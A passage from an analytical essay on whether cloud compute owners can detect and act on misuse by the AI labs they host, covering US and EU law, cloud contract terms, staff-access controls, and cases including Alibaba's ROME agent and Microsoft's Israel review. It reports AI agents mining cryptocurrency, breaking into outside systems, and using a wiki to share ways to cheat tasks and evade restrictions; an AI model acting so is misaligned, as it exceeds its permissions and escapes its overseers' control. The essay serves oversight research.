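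Neither the new rule nor a May 2025 policy statement requires a compute owner to monitor a US lab. The new rule applies according to where a customer has its headquarters, regardless of what the customer does. Under the policy statement, as summarised by Kharon, a cloud company might need a licence if it knew that a model for a Chinese-headquartered company was linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

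### Laws on AI safety

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026), New York's RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 all place their safety duties on companies that develop the most capable models. These laws do not require a company that only rents out machines to monitor its customers or report on them. Google is both a developer and a compute owner, but its duties as a developer concern its own models.

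SB 53 at least addresses the internal use of models. Large developers must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from it, and must send summaries of their assessments to the state. But the lab's own management produces these documents, so leaders who were misusing the models could leave the misuse out.

SB 53 also requires California's emergency office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from both developers and the public. A compute owner could report there, but it would still have to comply with the Stored Communications Act, because the office is a government body. SB 53's new whistleblower protections will not help a compute owner's staff much, because they cover a developer's own employees whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents, and Amazon's data-centre engineers do not do that job for Anthropic.

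In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess customers that could train the biggest models and to be able to shut down their machines promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a later bill, SB 53, left these duties out.

Congress is considering three major bills on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The bills' central provisions concern developers and regulators. An evaluator inside a lab could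 ask what 20,000 chips were doing and check the answer against the lab's logs, which a compute owner normally can't do.

### Europe's duty to report threats to life

The European Union's Digital Services Act prohibits governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they carry or store, or to search actively for illegal activity. But if a hosting service learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and give them all relevant information it has. This duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen.

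This duty applies to cloud companies. The Act defines hosting as storing information at a customer's request, and its introductory text lists cloud computing as an example. An owner would have a weak argument that the chips it rents to an AI lab only compute and don't store, because the lab also keeps its training data and model weights on the owner's machines.

A bigger obstacle is that the Act applies only to services offered to customers established or located in the EU. It would cover a French lab renting machines from Microsoft, but probably not a Californian lab renting machines in Indiana, unless the Californian lab signed the contract through a European subsidiary.

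The duty also applies only when the compute owner suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. An unexplained rise in power use would not meet that standard, but a log that showed someone using a model to attack a hospital's computers probably would. A plan to rig an election might not qualify, either under this duty or under the US emergency exception.

The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide yearly revenue. For Amazon, that could be about $44 billion if regulators counted the whole group's revenue, more than twice the $20 billion cost of a cut-off assumed in the model. A regulator is unlikely to impose the maximum for one missed report, but even a small fraction of it would exceed the cost of calling the police.

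### What the standard terms allow

A compute owner with no legal duty to act may still have a contractual right to do so. Cloud contracts include acceptable-use policies, and those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google all forbid customers to break the law, violate other people's rights or attack other computers. Microsoft and Google also forbid mining cryptocurrency without permission, so an engineer who secretly mined on a lab's machines would put the lab in breach.

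A lab's leaders can misuse its models without breaking any of these rules. A chief executive who uses an unreleased model to plan a political campaign may be violating the lab's internal policy, but the cloud contract doesn't require the lab to follow that policy. Secretly training a model to obey its makers might amount to fraud against the people who later buy it, but the compute owner would have to know about the secret training to recognise the fraud.

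When a customer breaks the rules, the standard terms let the owner act but don't require it to. Amazon's July 2021 policy lets it investigate suspected violations and disable whatever breaks the rules. The previous version stated explicitly that Amazon took on no obligation to investigate. Microsoft's terms let it suspend a service, but only to the extent reasonably necessary. The customer's promise to follow the rules is made to the owner, so outsiders harmed by the misuse generally can't demand that the owner enforce it.

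The procedures are written for an honest customer that wants to fix the problem. Under its standard terms as of 2025, Google notifies a customer that has broken the policy and may suspend the service if the customer doesn't correct the violation within 24 hours. Microsoft also gives reasonable notice before suspending a customer, unless it believes it must suspend at once. Notice makes sense when a hacker has taken over a customer's account, but if the lab's leaders are the ones breaking the rules, it warns them and gives them a day to move the job or delete the evidence.

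Amazon's standard agreement lets it suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if the customer's use endangers the security of others or could expose Amazon to liability. Google can also suspend a customer immediately in some cases, such as when it reasonably believes the law requires it to. But a large lab negotiates its own contract and may have obtained longer notice periods or a stricter standard of proof. Anthropic's hosting contracts are not public, so outsiders don't know whether it obtained such terms.

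### Promises not to look

The Stored Communications Act restricts what a compute owner tells others, but it does not stop the owner from looking at what customers have stored on its machines. The owner's contracts with customers do limit when it can look. Amazon's standard agreement allows it to access customer content only to maintain or provide the service, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Google and Microsoft make similar promises. These exceptions do not cover a mere suspicion that a customer's leaders are misusing their own models.

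In 2012, Microsoft read a blogger's Hotmail account to find out which employee had leaked Windows code to him. Its terms allowed the search, but when the case became public in 2014, Microsoft learned how much customers care about the privacy of their content. Critics pointed out that it had been advertising its email as more private than Google's. Within days, Microsoft announced that it would refer future cases to the police instead of inspecting customers' private content itself.

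Business customers have even more at stake. A hospital can't put patient records on rented machines if the owner's staff may browse through them. Labs rent from companies that compete with them, and Anthropic would be unlikely to keep its model weights in Google's data centres if Google's researchers could open the files. A promise not to look at customers' data is therefore part of what the owner sells. If an owner broke that promise to investigate one lab, even for a good reason, every other customer would have to consider whether the owner might do the same to them.

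Cloud companies now use technical controls to restrict or record their staff's access to customers' data. Amazon's Nitro system, which also runs its AI servers, gives staff no way to log in to a customer's machine or read its memory, and Amazon's terms have included that assurance since 2023. Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log of when Google's staff accessed their content and why. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets a customer approve or reject an engineer's request for access, except in emergencies or when Microsoft receives a legal demand.

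These tools protect a lab from a dishonest engineer at the compute owner, but they also hinder an investigation of the lab's leaders. With Customer Lockbox, an investigator would have to ask the suspects for permission to look at the lab's data. With Google's log, the suspects would learn that someone had looked. On a Nitro machine, Amazon's investigators couldn't look even if the company's lawyers approved.

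European privacy law adds another limit when content includes personal data, such as users' conversations with a chatbot. The compute owner normally handles such data for the lab and may do so only on the lab's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. Heim and colleagues point out that information about a company's workloads raises fewer privacy problems, because the law mainly protects individuals. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that privacy is a greater obstacle to overseeing everyday use of a model than to overseeing training, because an overseer would have to examine individual queries.

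*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether cloud companies could check a small group of customers automatically, using privacy-protecting techniques. It doubts that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable, or that misuse would need enough computing to look unusual, even for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software, where a model does better the longer it runs. The second doubt is especially strong for a lab with a million chips.

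Compute owners do examine content when they sell access to AI models. Microsoft, for example, uses software to check requests to OpenAI's models on Azure for abuse. As of 2025, it could store requests for up to 30 days so that staff could review suspicious ones, though some large customers could opt out. But a lab's leaders can run their own model directly on rented machines, where their requests don't pass through these checks.

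### An engineer notices heavy use at night

Suppose an engineer at a US compute owner sees that a Californian partner lab's machines, which used to be half idle between midnight and five in the morning, have been running at full power during those hours for two weeks. The engineer can think of an innocent explanation, since fewer people use chatbots at night and the lab may have started using the spare chips for research, but nobody has told the engineer that this is the reason.

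The engineer's employer has no legal duty to act, whether by investigating further, asking the lab or telling the authorities. If it discovered that an intruder had broken in and exposed personal data, data-protection terms would generally require it to tell the lab promptly, but it would not have to tell the government.

The compute owner is free to study its own records to see which machines are involved, when the pattern began and whether the lab booked extra capacity. It may also ask its usual contact at the lab, or go to the lab's board if it distrusts management. The Stored Communications Act doesn't prohibit either conversation. The compute owner is also free to do nothing, and most companies probably would if their only evidence was heavy machine use.

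But the contract forbids the cloud company from opening the lab's files or reading the model's outputs to investigate. The Act also bars it from sending the lab's usage records to the FBI on a hunch. The Act would let it give those records to a journalist, but the lab could then sue for breach of confidentiality. Heavy use alone would not justify suspending the service, since the lab has paid for the chips and may use them at any hour.

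The cloud company can do more if the lab asks for help with a faulty server and the engineer, while fixing it, sees a log of a model breaking into a bank's network. The break-in violates the acceptable-use policy, so the company may start the suspension procedure. It may also give the log to the police, because the engineer found it by accident and it appears to concern a crime. It is still not allowed to include two weeks of usage records unless another exception applies.

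If the target is a hospital and patients are in danger, the emergency exception lets the employer disclose the log and the records immediately, though US law does not require it to. If the customer were a French lab, the Digital Services Act would probably require the employer to tell the authorities.

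## When the compute owner did raise the alarm: Microsoft's warning to OpenAI and Alibaba's firewall

US law allows a compute owner to tell a lab about suspicious activity, and at least one has done so. In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. They believed these people might have ties to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and Microsoft alerted OpenAI.

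### What Microsoft saw, and what followed

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) made the warning public on 29 January 2025, citing anonymous sources. By then Microsoft and OpenAI were jointly investigating whether the DeepSeek-linked group had broken OpenAI's terms of service or got around its limits on how much data a customer may take.

The suspected purpose was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Earlier that month, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that it said rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The news set off a fall in technology shares, including Microsoft's, that erased almost $1 trillion in a day. OpenAI confirmed only that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" but gave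 no details, and Microsoft declined to comment. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI seems to have published the joint investigation's findings, so outsiders still can't tell whether Microsoft's researchers were right about who was behind the activity.

This was an easy decision for Microsoft. It was OpenAI's largest investor and sold OpenAI's models to its own customers, so a cheap copy threatened its income too. In the model of the owner's decision, L was large, G was close to zero, and C was small because Microsoft only had to send a message to a partner that wanted to receive it. Microsoft also didn't need to accuse anyone publicly.

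It is less clear that Microsoft noticed the activity *because* it owned the machines. Bloomberg's sources did not explain what the researchers were looking at. It may have been traffic on Azure, but Microsoft also runs a large security business that tracks hackers through other organisations' networks. Microsoft (2025) describes how, in July 2025, its incident-response staff investigated a break-in at an organisation where hackers had been present for months, and found malware that received its orders through another OpenAI interface. A security firm with no data centres could have made the same discovery.

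### Alibaba's firewall and the ROME model

No such doubt surrounds a case at Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, where the cloud's own equipment exposed misuse by an AI model. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how an Alibaba team trained ROME, an agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) meant mainly for programming. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. ROME's training servers ran on Alibaba Cloud, so the compute owner and the lab belonged to the same group.

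Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, a service that checks a customer's network traffic against security rules, reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team met urgently and at first suspected an ordinary cause, such as a wrong setting or a hacker. But the violations kept coming back at irregular times and in several training runs.

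The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its own training records. The odd traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started these actions without being asked, and its tasks did not require them. Among other things, it had opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside Alibaba and diverted some of the chips to mining. The first sign of this had come from the firewall, not from the team's usual measures of training progress.

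Alibaba needed both the firewall and the training records to find the cause. Alibaba Cloud could not have told from the traffic alone whether it came from a misbehaving model, a hacker, or an employee earning money on the side. The logs of what the model had done showed the cause, but such logs are customer content. A compute owner with no ties to the lab would have promised not to read them, so it would have had to pass on the alert and leave the investigation to the lab.

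The alert did not depend on common ownership, since cloud companies sell managed firewalls to ordinary customers. But common ownership may have affected what happened afterwards. The team described the episode in a public paper and used it to design safety training for the model. A lab that rented from another company might have preferred to fix the problem quietly, and its contract would normally have barred the cloud company from discussing it.

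A dishonest employee could produce similar traffic, so ROME is good evidence that an owner's everyday security tools can catch misuse at a lab, at least when the traffic breaks an existing rule.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from several labs entered or interfered with other organisations' systems during tests and training. Many of these models ran on rented machines, so compute owners had plenty of chances to notice. As far as the public record shows, none raised the alarm.

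| Incident | Who noticed | Time from start to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems, July | Hugging Face | A few days |
| Claude models in outside systems, four incidents from January on | Anthropic, in its own records | Up to seven months |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, from May | A moderator of the wiki, then outside researchers | Weeks for the moderator, over three months for the researchers |
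| Gemini in three companies' systems, May | Google knew by July | About two months |

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for the answers to a hacking test OpenAI had set them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own anomaly detection, which uses AI to sort security alerts, found the intrusion. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the models were its own.

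OpenAI had worked this out from an alert on 19 July, which came from its own cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to its later technical report. That day, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator control of a cluster that the company ran on a managed cloud service, and had used stolen credentials to create new entry points from the internet. The cloud supplier was well placed to see this. OpenAI's tool may well have drawn on the supplier's logs, but the alert went to OpenAI.

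Another cloud company, Modal, had unknowingly hosted part of the attack. One of its customers had left a program open to anyone on the internet, and an agent used it as a base for getting into Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, says in Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) that its platform "was not compromised in any way" and points to the customer's mistake. Modal's security worked by that standard, but a cloud company that watches only for damage to its own platform will miss an attack that passes through a customer's machines to reach someone else.

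OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three cases within two days, the earliest from April. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In one case, Claude had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour. Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, only in August, while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator.

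One of the Claude models had scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets. Cloud companies' abuse teams look for that kind of traffic, but here they may have had a reason to ignore it. The tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking skills for several labs, and attack traffic from a security tester's machines can look routine. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a misconfiguration by Irregular also let a Meta model break into another firm's systems.

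Compute owners may have noticed more than outsiders know. Microsoft's warning about DeepSeek became public only because somebody talked to a reporter, and a similar warning to OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 could have stayed secret. But both labs have since published detailed accounts of how they found these incidents, and Anthropic would have had little reason to say it found them by searching old records if a supplier had tipped it off.

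### When the lab preferred silence

Google did not announce that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, describes how the model found or guessed login details during another of Irregular's tests. Willison notes that Google had known since July but confirmed the story only in September, after the Journal asked. Google said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

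Google, which is both a lab and a compute owner, had been more forthcoming in February, when it was the victim. It voluntarily published a report on outsiders who were trying to copy Gemini by prompting it, more than 100,000 times in one session. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) says the report "frames the company as the victim and the hero".

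The case of OpenAI's agents on the German wiki is a closer test, because the lab and the owner were separate companies. Starting in May, the agents used a nearly abandoned site for programmers as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on their tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. A moderator began deleting the pages in June, and the agents made backup copies. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials learned of the episode weeks before it became public in September and kept it quiet. Four people told them that some investigators at OpenAI wanted to look further but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false.

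The outside researchers who exposed the episode found it by searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that they identified nearly 17,000 edits by agents, about 98.5% of them from Microsoft's Azure machines. Reuters later spoke to investigators who had found agents on more than ten other sites, and some of these investigators also traced the activity to Azure.

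There is no sign that Microsoft knew. Some 17,000 short messages, spread over weeks, are a tiny amount of traffic for a global cloud, and they went to a harmless public website. Anyone reading the wiki could see that the messages were strange, but Microsoft would have had to read its customer's content to notice. The episode shows that an owner can host months of activity that a lab would rather not discuss, and that members of the public may find it first. It does not show that an owner covered for a lab.

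### If the head of the team had ordered the mining

Neither Microsoft nor Alibaba Cloud had to oppose the people in charge of the lab. OpenAI's leaders wanted to know who was copying their models, and the ROME team wanted to know who was using its chips. Both alarms also protected the compute owner's money or network.

Suppose instead that the head of the ROME team had secretly ordered the mining. The firewall would have raised the same alert, because it reacts to traffic regardless of who caused it. But a managed firewall normally sends its alerts to the customer, so the team's head could have been among the first to read it, and could then have told staff that a security exercise was under way or had the firewall rule changed. Anyone who wanted to check would have needed the training logs, which the team's head controlled.

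Staff can accept an explanation of that kind even when nobody is hiding anything. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring tool detected machines probing its research network. Staff traced the activity to an authorised hacking test, and the colleagues on call advised that the test could continue. If a lab's leaders were the culprits, they would also decide which tests were authorised.

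Most misuse by a lab's leaders would not set off the firewall, because they can do it inside the lab's network, without the unusual outside traffic that mining and theft produce.

A separate compute owner would still have one advantage over the lab's staff, because the suspects could not order it to stop looking. The ROME alerts kept returning after the team first blamed them on an ordinary fault. If a customer kept dismissing alerts while the traffic that triggered them continued, the owner could see this in its own records and raise it with the lab's board. To do so, it would need to keep a copy of the alerts and make someone on its staff responsible for reading them.

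## Microsoft and the Israeli military's use of Azure

In September 2025, Microsoft switched off some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to Israel's Ministry of Defense. Journalists had reported that a military intelligence unit was using Azure to store Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. The unit's commander had championed the project, so Microsoft could not just alert the customer and leave it to investigate. Microsoft relied on business records to make its decision and did not open any of the customer's files. It must already have held many of those records four months earlier, when it announced that it had found nothing wrong.

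### The first review

Reporters had described much of the military's use of Azure before Microsoft said anything about it. In January 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* listed Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, among dozens of army units that bought Azure services. An officer who had served in the unit told the magazine that Azure staff visited an army base to discuss running a surveillance system on Microsoft's cloud.

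A month later, the Associated Press obtained internal Microsoft data. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reported that the Israeli military was storing more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) on Microsoft's servers by July 2024. An intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance.

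Microsoft (2025) responded in May that it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to find further facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft added that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

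Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish the firm's report. It also would not tell the Associated Press whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military, according to *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025).

### What journalists reported in August

On 6 August, The Guardian published a much more specific account with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters had interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained leaked Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank to a separate, customised area of Azure. Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

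The documents suggested that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The military said it acts in accordance with international law.

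Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had met the unit's then commander, Yossi Sariel, at the company's headquarters in late 2021. According to the leaked documents, Nadella called the partnership "critical" and promised resources for it. Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended for only ten minutes, that the meeting was about cybersecurity, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians through its services.

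These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The documents apparently did not describe the project's ultimate purpose, so Nadella could have backed a large storage deal without learning what the files would contain. Managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had clearer hints. One intelligence source said the managers were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", because the unit had told them it was running out of room for audio files.

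### The second review

On 15 August, Microsoft opened a formal review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. The review was still under way on 25 September, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. He did not name the unit.

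Smith wrote that two principles guided the review: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers therefore read only Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. They found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

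| | First review, May 2025 | Second review, August 2025 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted by | Employees' concerns and press reports | The Guardian's report of 6 August |
| Main question | Had anyone used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or broken its terms? | Had one unit stored calls from mass surveillance on Azure? |
| Reviewers | Microsoft and an unnamed firm | Covington & Burling and technical consultants |
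| Evidence | Interviews with employees, and documents | Microsoft's business records |
| Finding | No evidence of harm or of a breach | Evidence for parts of the report |

Billing records can show how many terabytes a customer stores, in which country, and which AI services it buys. Someone who has already heard about an archive of phone calls in the Netherlands can check whether the figures fit. But the figures would also fit a ministry that kept backups abroad and translated foreign news. Even the estimate of 200 million hours depends on the assumption that the files are audio, which a storage bill can't show. The reviewers may have learned more from emails, because Microsoft's engineers had worked closely with the unit, but Microsoft has not published any emails.

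Smith acknowledged this gap when he thanked The Guardian and said that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information the company "could not access" because of its privacy commitments to customers. Making a case for acting required both what people in the unit knew about the files' contents and what Microsoft knew about how much storage the ministry used and where.

Neither Smith nor Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, states outright that the ministry broke the terms. The summary explains that Microsoft gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services was within the rules. A customer with an innocent explanation could have offered it without Microsoft having to open any of the customer's files. Microsoft does not report restoring any of the services.

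### Why the first review found nothing

The ministry had been storing data in the Netherlands for years before the first review, so Microsoft must have had billing records for it. Microsoft said it reviewed the matter again because The Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". This explanation is partly convincing, because a ministry with hundreds of Azure subscriptions produces a lot of records, and a reviewer who knows the unit, the country and the type of file can search them far more easily than one who is asked whether Azure has been used to harm anyone.

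But the earlier reports were also specific. By the end of February, anyone could read that Unit 8200 was an Azure customer and that the military stored thousands of terabytes with Microsoft and processed intercepted calls there. A reviewer who took those reports seriously would have checked what Unit 8200 was storing.

The first review's choice of sources may explain more. It is understood to have relied on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, according to Arab News, summarising a further report by The Guardian. Senior executives in the United States had begun to doubt those assurances and wondered whether some employees felt more loyalty to their country than to Microsoft. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had posted online that they had served in it or were reservists.

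An honest employee might also have been unable to answer, because some of Microsoft's work for Israel required a security clearance, which can bar an employee from discussing a project even with a superior. One of Microsoft's later reforms is meant to help employees "navigate security clearance requirements", which suggests the reviewers came across this problem, though Microsoft does not say so.

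Microsoft also had less reason to investigate thoroughly in May. Its internal documents from 2023 estimated that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. By August, a second denial would have been dangerous because journalists had Microsoft's documents and could have contradicted it. The Dutch servers also exposed Microsoft to European law. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law.

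Microsoft has not published a full report from either review, so outsiders can't tell which of these reasons mattered most, but none of them is a shortage of records. Microsoft could have reached the September finding in May if its reviewers had asked employees about one unit's storage and compared their answers with the bills.

### Protests, dismissals and a departure

Some Microsoft employees had been objecting for more than a year. In 2024, a group founded No Azure for Apartheid to campaign against the company's contracts with Israel. Microsoft fired two members that October after they held an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza, as O'Brien reported in *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (2024). In May 2025, an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference.

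In late August 2025, while the second review was under way, protesters occupied Smith's office. Police arrested seven people, including two current employees, whom Microsoft then dismissed. A spokesperson quoted by CTech blamed "serious breaches of company policies" connected with a break-in, so by its own account Microsoft was punishing the employees for how they protested, not for their views. A coalition of legal groups accused the company of suppressing internal advocacy, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

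The protests made the contracts more embarrassing, but in his memo Smith credited The Guardian's reporting for the review. That reporting depended on insiders, including sources at Microsoft and whoever leaked the documents. An employee who saw these dismissals might well conclude that talking to a journalist in secret was safer than objecting in public.

In May 2026, Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the general manager of its Israeli subsidiary, would step down at the end of the month. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises the subsidiary's growth under him and gives no reason for his departure other than "a new professional path". The Israeli business newspaper Globes connected it with the defence contracts. Its article *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft investigators had come to Israel to examine the sales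 staff who dealt with the defence ministry, and had questioned Haimovich about a claim that local management had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France took charge temporarily.

Microsoft declined to comment on the Globes report, so the connection rests on unnamed sources. The National (2026) reported that No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to hide its own actions. If Globes is right, Microsoft's headquarters spent at least part of the inquiry finding out what its subsidiary had known.

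### What the cut-off achieved

Microsoft disabled only some of the ministry's subscriptions. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that this would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

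The unit also had time to take its data elsewhere. Fifty days passed between The Guardian's report and Smith's announcement. Copying all 11,500 terabytes would take about eleven days at 100 gigabits per second, a speed that large data centres can easily provide. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), The Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after its August article, and that Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's final summary mentions reports of a planned move to "a competing cloud platform", without naming it.

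The cut-off therefore ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, as far as anyone knows, but probably not the surveillance itself. It also cost Microsoft business beyond the services it disabled. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, which hold the Israeli government's main cloud contract, Project Nimbus. The ministry reportedly still wanted to renew its agreement with Microsoft at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale.

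### In defence of the privacy rule

Nobody examined the military's files during the second review, which is an obvious flaw. The Decoder points out that outsiders still don't know exactly what the military kept on Azure or how it used it. Examining the data for a few hours might have answered both questions.

Microsoft has good reasons for its rule. Smith pointed to a commercial one, the business value of customers' "rock solid trust". A search would also have required lawyers or engineers to listen to private calls, invading the callers' privacy a second time. And once an owner makes an exception for a popular cause, it will find it harder to refuse the next request, which might come from a government looking for dissidents.

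The privacy rule did not prevent Microsoft from acting, either. A company can stop serving a customer on less proof than a court would need to convict someone. As Smith wrote, Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. But the rule made Microsoft dependent on outsiders to discover the problem. If nobody in the unit had talked to reporters, Microsoft would probably have continued to see the storage as a growing account with a satisfied customer.

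### The reforms and their critics

Covington suggested improvements once it had finished its factual review. Microsoft announced five sets of changes in June 2026:

- It is strengthening the reviews it carries out before signing contracts related to national security.
- It will re-examine how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
- It will periodically review how its policies on acceptable use and national security apply as projects or political conditions change.
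- It will give employees more guidance on those policies and on when to refer a question upwards.
- It has opened a reporting channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can raise concerns about how Microsoft develops or deploys its technology, anonymously if they wish.

The reporting channel, which Smith had announced to staff the previous autumn, addresses the first review's worst weakness. An engineer in Israel who suspected what the audio files were could now tell headquarters without going through local managers. But the summary doesn't commit Microsoft to act on such a report or to tell anyone outside the company what it found. It also doesn't mention any plan to routinely search billing and storage records for signs of misuse.

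Most critics welcomed the cut-off but wanted Microsoft to do more. Human Rights Watch, in *Israel/Palestine* (2025), called it "an important first step" and argued that years of reports about Israel's surveillance of Palestinians should already have led Microsoft to examine this customer more closely. Amnesty International (2025) asked Microsoft to investigate all its sales of surveillance technology and AI to Israel. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, credited Microsoft with responding to evidence when Google and Amazon had not. But EFF also complained that Microsoft had never explained which services it had suspended, and that the public had to guess whether Haimovich's departure was connected.

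Microsoft was slow to publish its findings. In August 2025 it promised to share them once the review was complete. In May 2026 five rights groups protested, in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, that the law firm had finished and Microsoft had still released nothing. The summary released a month later is a few pages long, mostly about Microsoft's human rights programme, and adds no new facts about what the ministry did. It also doesn't mention the departures from Microsoft Israel.

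Shareholders did not force Microsoft to act. In July 2025, 60 investors asked the company to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI, but they held only $80 million of shares in a company worth trillions. That December, shareholders rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks work, as The National reported. In August 2026, protesters were still demanding an end to the remaining contracts, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

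### How far the case applies to a partner lab

A compute owner that hosts an AI lab has the same kinds of records that Microsoft relied on, and could use them in much the same way. The owner of the million chips in the earlier example would not notice anything odd about the use of 20,000 of them. But if an employee of the lab reported that the chief executive had taken that many for a private project on a certain date, the owner could check the report against machine assignments, network traffic and support tickets. It could then ask the lab's board for an explanation, as Microsoft asked the ministry, all without reading any of the lab's files.

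The owner would also have to be careful about relying on its engineers and account managers who work with the lab every day. They may admire the lab's leaders, hope to be hired by them, or be bound by confidentiality agreements. If headquarters takes their word, it may repeat the mistake Microsoft made in May 2025.

Such a tip is less likely to come from a lab, though. A large military unit ran the phone archive for years, and enough people knew that reporters could find several willing to talk. If a handful of executives at a lab relied on AI systems to do the work, they might be the only people who knew.

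Microsoft also had clearer rules to apply than a cloud company policing an AI lab might have. It interpreted its terms as forbidding mass surveillance of civilians, so it only had to establish what the ministry was doing. A cloud company that part-owns a lab might learn exactly what the lab's leaders were doing and still find no breach of its terms.

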